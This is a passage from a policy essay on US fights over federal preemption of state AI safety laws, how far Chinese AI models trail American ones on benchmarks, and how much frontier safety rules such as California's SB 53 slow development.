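Opponents mostly argued about legal authority and said little about China. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, said that an executive order cannot block states. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) also quotes Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, who pointed out that a Republican Congress had now rejected the policy twice. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, did address the claim about competitiveness. He saw no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing state laws, or that they lacked a voice in the state debates, given the hundreds of millions of dollars they had put into political action committees that year. Butler is an opponent of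 the industry and did not itemise that figure.

The administration carried out the order slowly. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but in May the Commerce Department's list was still stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The administration had more success in individual states. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law, and on 14 May, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement based on notices to consumers.

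The White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's AI safety bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia went on to beat a sitting Republican senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though state primaries depend on many things besides AI policy.

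### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for a national law. Sacks said it responded to fifty state regimes that threatened to "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". The framework would bar states from regulating the development of AI, penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, or unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that are lawful without it. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported that states would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their say over where data centres go, and control of their own purchases.

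Under one test in the framework, which builds the race into law, states should not act contrary to the national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance" (quoted in Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Read broadly, this test would cover any state rule that slows a developer down. The framework also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said the framework would leave the industry as "the Wild West". Texas's Republican legislature had just banned the development of AI that encourages suicide or crime, and a law professor, Saurabh Vishnubhakat, told the Associated Press that a federal law along these lines could override parts of the Texas code. The AP story, WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), also reports that Blackburn responded more warmly,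 calling the framework a roadmap. She had defeated the moratorium but was willing to accept preemption in exchange for other protections. Her own bill would override state laws while protecting children, artists and conservative speech and imposing a duty of care on chatbot developers.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan worked out a different deal in the House. Their discussion draft of 4 June would have put a three-year freeze on state laws governing how companies build AI models, but let states keep regulating how people use them. In return, the largest developers would publish safety plans and admit independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes critics' objection that how a model is built matters most for safety.

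Software industry groups backed the draft. Unions and consumer groups attacked the freeze, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that companies would use it to challenge other state laws in court. Ted Lieu, who had led a House AI task force with Obernolte, and fellow Democrats said the draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the draft's supporters and opponents.

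The sponsors split the draft and on 23 July introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers but leave their general laws and protections for minors in place. It would also let the Commerce Secretary order restrictions on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that broke such an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

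The appeal to foreign rivals had become milder by then. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, announcing the bill, quoted him as wanting rules that keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had told a panel in May that a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. Neither went as far as Cruz, who had spoken of a gift to communist China. The bill needed Democratic votes, and that kind of language would have done little to win them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group, liked the bill better than the draft, but objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that it overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no route for reporting violations.

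In September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The midterms and the federal floor

The Republicans then lost Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the new House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats also flipped six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and took full control of six more states, so more state AI laws are likely.

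On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaced the FRONTIER Act's limit on state laws with floor preemption. The new version would also require more incident reporting, audits, and disclosure when companies use AI to help build new models. Obernolte had not signed on by the end of the month, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

A floor is easy to apply when two laws differ in only one respect. If federal law required an audit every six months, it would override a state law requiring one every year, but not a state law requiring one every three months. The comparison would be harder if the state required audits every three months but let companies keep the results secret, while federal law required audits every six months and made companies publish the results. Somebody would have to decide which law was more protective. Broadband Breakfast lists this among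 the questions still open in Trahan's outline.

Her party cannot pass the change alone. The bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the 56 Democrats, and Trump could still veto it. The administration wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and a federal minimum that lets states pass stricter laws would be close to the opposite.

### One rule or weaker rules

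Supporters of preemption often switch between arguing for one national set of rules and arguing for fewer or lighter rules. A developer might lose some months meeting the strictest state's duties, and more months because the states' duties differ. A national law as strict as the strictest state's would remove only the second delay. The moratorium would have removed both, because it did not replace the state laws with federal duties. If all fifty states passed the same strict law, the patchwork would be gone, but people who think safety rules are making the country lose the race with China would still object because the first delay would remain.

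The case for one rule is strongest where legal duties conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, gave an example at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it, a conflict that hiring more lawyers can't fully resolve. States may also define the same AI product differently, leaving a company unsure which laws apply. Keith reports that Schruers warned that some services may leave states where compliance becomes too hard.

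The other main concern is the effect on small firms. Reason's article points out that large companies with legal departments can handle fifty sets of rules, whereas a start-up short of capital may never enter the market. This argument applies well to laws that cover every business using AI, but poorly to frontier safety laws, which mostly exempt small firms. Fiefia's bill, for example, had the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act and kept its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year.

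State laws also affect people outside the state. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a duty California imposes during training changes the product used by Texans, who can't vote for California's legislators. The White House made this point when it said the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. This effect on other states is a good reason for Congress to write the rules on development, and Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

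None of this depends on China, because conflicting duties would waste time even in a country with no rivals. A rival only makes the lost time matter more. CCIA's headline figure, a federal saving of about $600 billion through 2035, consists mostly of extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

The first argument for state laws is that Congress has not acted. Blackburn complained on the Senate floor that it had failed to legislate on online privacy or deepfakes, and said, "But you know who has passed it? It is our states." The second argument is that people are already being harmed. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, wrote to Congress in 2025 that a moratorium would license companies to market dangerous products. She has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Waiting ten years for a federal law would hurt families like hers whatever China does.

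States can also try out rules that Congress later copies, as has already happened with frontier AI. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the June draft as turning leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, Congress would have had fewer state laws to copy. Fiefia used the same reasoning against even a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

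These two cases are easier to reconcile than the politics suggests. Alan Butler, who has fought every federal move against state laws, told the December panel that a sufficiently strong federal law could serve as a common standard, with courts settling direct conflicts. Schruers said that companies wanted a harmonised approach, not preemption for its own sake. They still disagree about how strict the rules should be, and the need for a single rule cannot settle that. Anyone who wants lighter rules because of China has to show that *s* is large.

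### Has the argument won votes?

Congress has never passed a law preempting state AI laws, though supporters of preemption had a Republican House, Senate and president for nearly two years. The House passed the moratorium as part of an enormous budget bill that most Republicans supported for other reasons. States that gave way, such as Colorado and Utah, did so after the administration pressured them directly with a lawsuit or a letter. The bill that attracted a Democratic sponsor gained that support after its drafters added audits and safety plans.

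The China argument has won more support in the dispute over chips. Republicans could not get preemption into the defence bill in 2025. A year later Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported using the next one to restrict chip sales to China, after reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had been close to Nvidia's chief executive. Congress had not voted on these restrictions by the start of December. The comparison is imperfect, because the chip proposals burden one unpopular company and its Chinese customers, while the moratorium threatened laws that governors of both parties had signed. But it fits what Skrmetti and Dorsey wrote. Republicans who worry about China will readily vote to restrict China, and some see no connection between that worry and a Tennessee law about singers' voices.

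The China argument may be more useful for stopping a bill than for passing one. Passing preemption required either 60 senators or a budget bill and the support of nearly every Republican. But the Speaker largely decides what reaches the House floor, so Johnson needed no votes when he cited the race in September 2026 as a reason not to rush through federal safeguards. Jeffries is due to become Speaker in January.

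## How close is China, and what would it gain by leading?

Politicians who warn that China will catch up rarely say how far behind it is. Researchers' estimates from 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months, and those based on a broad set of tests mostly fall between four and eight months.

### How a score becomes a number of months

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the American lead on a given day as the time since the best American score was last no higher than the best Chinese score as of that day, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lead averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

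A quicker way to estimate the lag in time is to divide the gap in points by how fast the best score rises, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average. This is a fair stand-in for the gap between the countries, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. At 14 points a year, 8 points takes about seven months to gain, but Epoch AI puts the same lag at four months.

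The most likely reason is that the frontier sped up. The top score was about 154 in November 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At 20 points a year, an 8-point gap amounts to just under five months. A follower can therefore be fewer months behind even if the gap in ability stays the same.

Models also come out at intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. Suppose American models scored 158 in January and 163 in May, and a Chinese model scores 160 in August. The lag is seven months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, and three months if measured from the May model, which it doesn't match. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes both methods but prefers to fit a smooth line through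 each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

### Why the estimates disagree

The American government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It used a method from school testing, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

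*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)).

The testers estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, from the record of which model solved which task. They scale the ability scores so that a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI put the lead at eight months.

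DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released only two months earlier. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Developers can't train their models for PortBench's questions because they haven't seen them, while the mathematics scores are too close to 100% to show much of a gap.

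CAISI works for a government that wants America to lead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. Chinese developers are also not the only ones who choose tests that flatter their models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes tuning models for benchmarks as standard practice across the industry, though it also says that the model GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is probably narrower than its leading American competitors.

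Assessments of GLM-5.2, the previous model in that series, differed widely. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that the model had "rocked the internet" by matching Anthropic's newest public model at carrying out long tasks on its own. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched an American model from about six months earlier (December 2025) overall, and one from about four months earlier (February) in hacking.

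The most alarming headlines give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put it at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, based on scores on the LiveBench test of 81.1 for DeepSeek's newest model and 83.4 for Anthropic's best. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) adds that only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese.

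Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28% lower. Converting that gap into months would require knowing how fast scores on the index have been rising.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the model ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index, and Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. By mid-September K3 ranked ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). K3 was never that close in hacking. In a joint British and American test, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, Shen (2026) reported in *China's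 Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. CAISI gave the result a wide margin of error because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

The highest estimate, nine months, is partly a forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and adds the expected effect of two American measures. The Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese firms renting chips in other Asian countries, and American companies had improved their defences against distillation. Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. The article also cites Epoch AI for a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence", but this appears to be a finding that Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October about cybersecurity alone.

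The first premise of the China argument, that China is close behind or gaining, is therefore half right. China is close, but after gaining during the summer of 2026, it seems to have lost ground in the autumn.

### Copied models and unreleased ones

Distillation, which trains a model on a better model's answers, can make a follower look more able to lead than it is. The new model may score nearly as well as the better one, but that doesn't show its developer could have reached that level first.

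There is disagreement about how much of China's progress is due to distillation. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that the practice was serious but could improve a model only to a limited extent. He pointed to original work that American researchers recognise, such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods for processing long texts with less compute.

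If he is wrong and copying explains most of it, then China is less of a threat to the American lead than its scores suggest. China's pace would depend on America's, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if the American frontier advanced more slowly.

Most comparisons use a model's public release date, which understates the American lead because developers and selected customers often have the model earlier. CAISI's July report included Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general release. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The best public American model in the comparison scored 41%, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Chinese developers may also be holding back models, which outsiders cannot test. A safety review that delays a public release does not take the model away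 from the government or the company that built it, so the later release date can overstate how much ability the country has lost.

### Chips, power, people and use

Chan told the committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the contest depended only on compute and the race to artificial general intelligence. China is also competing on cheap, efficient models, widespread use and robots. The table shows which country leads in each area, using his figures and those in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and Qian's essay on American anxiety about the lead.

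| Field | Who leads | Figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | United States | 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China | Epoch AI |
| Investment | United States | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026; Alibaba plans $53 billion over three years | Chan |
| Electricity | China | China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 | Chan |
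| Talent | United States | Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 | Qian |
| Use of open-weight models | China | Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Chan |
| Industrial use | Divided | China's Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025; American firms lead in self-driving cars | Chan |

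The gap in compute is far wider than the gap in model quality, and it is unlikely to close soon. Huawei, which makes about half of the AI chips that Chinese firms sell in China, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory by then and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined 99-fold advantage.

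Smuggling makes up part of China's shortfall in chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, though the true number could be less than half or more than double that. Excluding smuggled chips, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at that date, and that their share had been falling.

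This lead depends partly on what Washington allows Nvidia to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that supports the export controls, estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Someone who fears a narrow lead can therefore try to protect it with tight export controls, without changing any domestic safety rule. But Chan thinks the controls have also pushed China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia had over 90% of the Chinese market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese-made chips had taken nearly 41% of it.

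Electricity is China's clearest advantage, but Chan and Qian disagree about how much it matters. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power, and that no amount of electricity makes up for missing chips. Chan lists energy first among America's weaknesses, because American companies have the chips but may struggle to get enough power to run them. Both can be right, since they are describing different countries. On Chan's account, slow permits for power lines and generators are delaying the United States. That supports the China argument in disputes over data centres but has little bearing on testing or audits.

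The American lead in talent relies heavily on people from China, who make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States. Qian finds that Chinese companies struggle to attract these researchers because they pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute for experiments. China is stronger in published research, where it produces 41% of top papers, according to Caixin Global's account of the Stanford index.

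In everyday use, price often matters more than a few months' lead in quality. Chan notes that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast, capable and inexpensive. Still, Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms take in only about a tenth as much AI revenue as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Military use is the hardest field to judge because neither country publishes test results for it. China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. Of the skills outsiders can measure, hacking is the closest to military use, and the United States leads in it by about four to seven months.

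### What is Beijing trying to do?

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not even aiming at artificial general intelligence, though some Americans fear that China means to be first to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. China's main programmes, including the 2017 plan and a newer one called AI Plus, are meant to put AI to work in factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. The latest five-year plan makes robots and other AI-driven machines a major priority, and they are a key target for a new $138 billion state investment fund. The Chinese effort that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is a push to build a semiconductor industry that can do without foreign suppliers.

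The spending figures fit this account. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably be trying to match American data centres, but China is far behind them. Huawei's large AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

The evidence counts against the claim that Beijing is now racing for superintelligence, but a Chinese company could build artificial general intelligence without its government having planned it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about doing so. Beijing might also change its mind if it got more chips, since Chan says that China's focus on efficiency and wide use comes partly from its shortage of chips and capital. Its current strategy is therefore much weaker evidence of what it would do with three million H200s.

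It also does not weaken the more ordinary reasons for wanting to lead. If China cared only about factories, exports and its army, it would still be a serious rival in all three.

### What would a lead be worth?

The case for a decisive advantage depends mostly on AI improving itself. Once AI systems can do most AI research, each generation would help build the next one faster. If a model's ability doubles every year, a country that is six months ahead has models about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable, even though the rival still reaches each milestone only six months later. Ability has no agreed unit, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. A leader with seven times the compute could also run more AI researchers, and its lead in months would then grow too.

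Such a lead might matter most in war. Pete Hegseth, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, has said that military AI will be a race "and therefore speed wins". A country whose models were far better at finding software flaws could repair its own systems and break into its rival's. If those included the data centres where the rival was training its next model, the advantage might become permanent.

There are some signs of the first step. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than the recent trend predicted. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to AI research might be speeding up progress, but warn that the score is a single data point. Epoch AI also tested whether six models could automate the organisation by giving them 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, and Mantell and Stewart concluded "not yet".

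The first argument against a decisive advantage is that AI abilities spread quickly. In late 2022 some experts thought the United States was three or more years ahead of China, but that lead shrank to months. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release, and no model since has stayed there for much more than three months.

In an offline experiment, Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 study published security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser without human help, for about $1,000 each, though it failed with Chrome. The experiment is good evidence that AI hacking abilities are dangerous, but it gives little reason to think one country can keep them to itself, because anyone can download GLM-5.3.

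Adoption is also slow. An army has to buy a system, test it, connect it to old equipment and train people to use it, which takes much longer than six months. If China puts a six-month-old model into its factories this year and American firms take three years to start using a better one, the American lead on benchmarks will have brought little advantage in manufacturing.

Arbel and Tokson argue that the idea of a race that must be won no matter what is wrong both as a description of what is happening and as a guide to what governments should do. The strongest part of the descriptive objection is that AI development has no finish line. The race to the Moon had one, and the United States crossed it in 1969. When one country's model reaches 174 on an index, the other country can reach 174 a few months later and use its model just as well. A month of delay therefore means going without somewhat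 better technology for roughly a month.

A defender of the race can answer that it would end once AI can improve itself, and that short leads in the past prove little about a technology that does not exist yet. The short leads are also weak evidence about which country is ahead, because they were held by single models, and American companies overtook one another. The United States led Epoch AI's index without a break from 2023 to the end of 2025, with China several months behind.

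A narrow American lead both strengthens and weakens the China argument. The narrower the lead, the less delay it would take to put China in front. But the lead is narrow only because China has stayed close despite export controls and a large shortage of compute. If America's lead has not stopped China from catching up, people who fear a Chinese lead need to explain why it would stop America from doing so, especially when America would still have most of the world's chips. Their best explanation is that AI will soon gain an ability that gives whichever country has it first a lasting lead. That may be true, but it is a forecast about self-improving AI, and a new Chinese model's leaderboard rank does little to support it.

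## Do safety rules slow AI development enough to matter?

The American laws on frontier AI safety probably set developers back a few days at most. They require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to wait for anyone's approval before releasing a model. A rule that did make companies wait could delay them by months, and a strict limit on risk could delay them by more than the whole American lead. The third premise of the China argument, that the disputed rule slows the country down, is therefore true of some rules but barely true of others.

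### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri makes the most thorough attack on the premise. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, and asks whether dropping safety oversight would make them more secure. He argues that it would only if all three assumptions behind the "Regulation Sacrifice" held: that a lead would last, that safety rules add enough delay or expense to matter in the race, and that the result would be a net gain in security.

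Abiri questions whether a lead can last, because Chinese models catch up quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He attributes this to cheaper computing, openly published models and researchers who change jobs. These percentages can't be converted into months, and the United States has kept a lead of several months since then. Abiri also concedes that a year's advantage might be worth the sacrifice if it let a country secure its critical infrastructure. A lead can therefore be valuable even if it is temporary, so the assumption that it will last is less essential than he suggests.

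Abiri's main near-term security example is disinformation. He wants labels on AI-made media, disclosure by platforms and legal liability, and cites detection methods that are more than 95% accurate. But that figure comes from OpenAI's test of a tool for recognising images made by its own image generator. Such a tool wouldn't catch a foreign propagandist using an open-weight model, though duties on social media platforms would still cover what he posted. Abiri's case is stronger for biological weapons. If companies that make DNA must screen their orders, the screening works whichever country's model the attacker used, and it takes up none of AI developers' time.

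The third premise depends on how much safety rules slow AI development, and Abiri takes most of his evidence on this from other industries. He cites a review of 58 studies of environmental regulation, and credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with helping to create Tesla. But a duty to report AI incidents does not create customers for more capable models the way a rule favouring electric cars creates customers for a company that makes them. It may create some customers for better safety tests.

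Abiri's examples of fast regulation mostly compare one regulatory process with a slower one. Britain's financial regulator authorised firms in its supervised testing scheme 40% faster than under its usual procedure. The American drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. A 9.9-month review of each frontier model would still take longer than the entire American lead over China, which most broad estimates put at four to eight months. Abiri also presents a survey of investors as early data on AI regulation, but the survey asked about digital assets.

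One of his examples comes from AI. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58%. However, IBM adopted the standards voluntarily, and the figure is self-reported.

The premise fails if rules slow AI development very little, so Abiri doesn't need to show that they speed it up. One of the reviews he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. He admits that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year. He concludes that how a government regulates matters far more than whether it does. Whether AI laws slow development enough to matter therefore depends on what they require.

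### What the laws require

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall on developers that earned over $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, through weapons, crimes committed without human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

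The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" a new model's release, and can include it in the technical document that developers usually publish anyway. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Employees who report dangers are protected from retaliation.

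Much of what these rules require was already normal practice. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that the major developers had published frameworks voluntarily, but they made the practice compulsory because not every company was reporting enough.

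New York's law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is nearly a copy. As amended, it adds a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations, and a disclosure statement that large developers must keep on file to operate in the state. They must also pay fees to fund the office that supervises them.

The EU AI Act is broader. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report incidents. The Act does not require official approval before release. The EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act sets reporting deadlines, which *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* lists. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now restrict a model's access to the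 market and impose fines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply above | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2 to 10 days, depending on the harm |
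| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Both American laws are milder than earlier proposals. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits and allowed fines of up to 30% of a model's compute cost, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits. Someone who opposed the earlier bills because of China would need a separate argument against the laws that passed.

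### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published a measured cost of complying with these laws. The available figures are estimates, mostly by people who had already taken a side.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter European rules, estimated the cost of complying with a draft of the AI Act that was stricter than the final version. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) puts extra testing, outside evaluation and paperwork at about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, or 0.07% of the €2 billion it takes to build the model. The share is 1.34% for a model trained with a hundredth of the compute, because the paperwork costs the same for a small model as for a large one.

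The testing times in a footnote to that analysis matter more for the race than its main finding. The Future Society assumed that the extra internal testing would take three months for the smaller model and more than five for the larger one. If a company had to finish the model before testing it and finish the tests before releasing it, the rule would use up most of the American lead, even though it would cost very little.

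Opponents of the rules have also produced low estimates. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate the work it would create. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, roughly one full-time employee, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Even at $500 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost $1.4 million, less than 0.3% of the current revenue threshold for the law's strictest duties. The bill he analyzed was also stricter than the final law.

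Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the law is unpredictable, but it may only show that language models are bad at estimating compliance costs. AEI, the free-market think tank that published his article, used three models to estimate the first-year work under a proposed federal reporting rule for AI developers. The official estimate was 333 hours, and the models' estimates were 280, 380 and 1,140. AEI concluded that official figures are systematically too low, although one of the three models' estimates was lower than the official one.

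The larger cost estimates in the debate are usually for other kinds of law. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, estimated that a bill on automated decisions, which covered ordinary businesses, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats an estimate that the EU AI Act could add 17% to development costs. The Center for Data Innovation calculated in 2021 that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years, mostly because of its rules for "high-risk" uses such as vocational training and critical infrastructure. Researchers at CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank whose study supplied some of the numbers, replied that the Center had recombined them in an "incorrect and/or misleading way".

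### How many days does a rule take?

A company whose budget is growing can express a cost as a delay. If a rule adds a share *c* to its costs, and its spending multiplies by *g* each year, the rule sets it back by

*d* = 365 × ln(1 + *c*) ÷ ln *g* days.

If a company's spending triples every year, a rule that costs 1% of its budget delays it by about three days (ln 1.01 ÷ ln 3 × 365). Spending grew at close to that rate between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than three years apart and which cost $2.1 million and $41 million to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). If spending only doubled each year, the delay would be about five days. The delay does not grow over time, because a company that pays the 1% every year stays the same number of days behind where it would have been.

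A test that takes time has a different effect from one that costs money. A 30-day test before release delays public access by 30 days, but the developer can meanwhile use the finished model itself and work on the next one. If the developer runs the same test during development, it loses no time unless the test finds a problem. The figures below are illustrations, not measurements, and assume that spending triples every year.

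| Rule | Delay |
|---|---|
| Adds 0.07% to costs | About 6 hours |
| Adds 1% to costs | About 3 days |
| Adds 17% to costs | About 52 days |
| 30-day test run alongside development | None, unless the test finds a problem |
| 30-day test that holds up release | 30 days for the public, little or none for work on the next model |
| 30-day test that stops all development, four times a year | 120 days in every year |

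The formula assumes that money can replace whatever the rule uses up. That may not be true of staff, since very few people know how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The lost days could also compound if AI systems take over most AI research.

During SB 53's first year, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose faster than its earlier trend. This is some evidence that the law did not slow development by much, though progress might have been faster still without it. If SB 53 were delaying American developers by months, it would be surprising to see them speed up.

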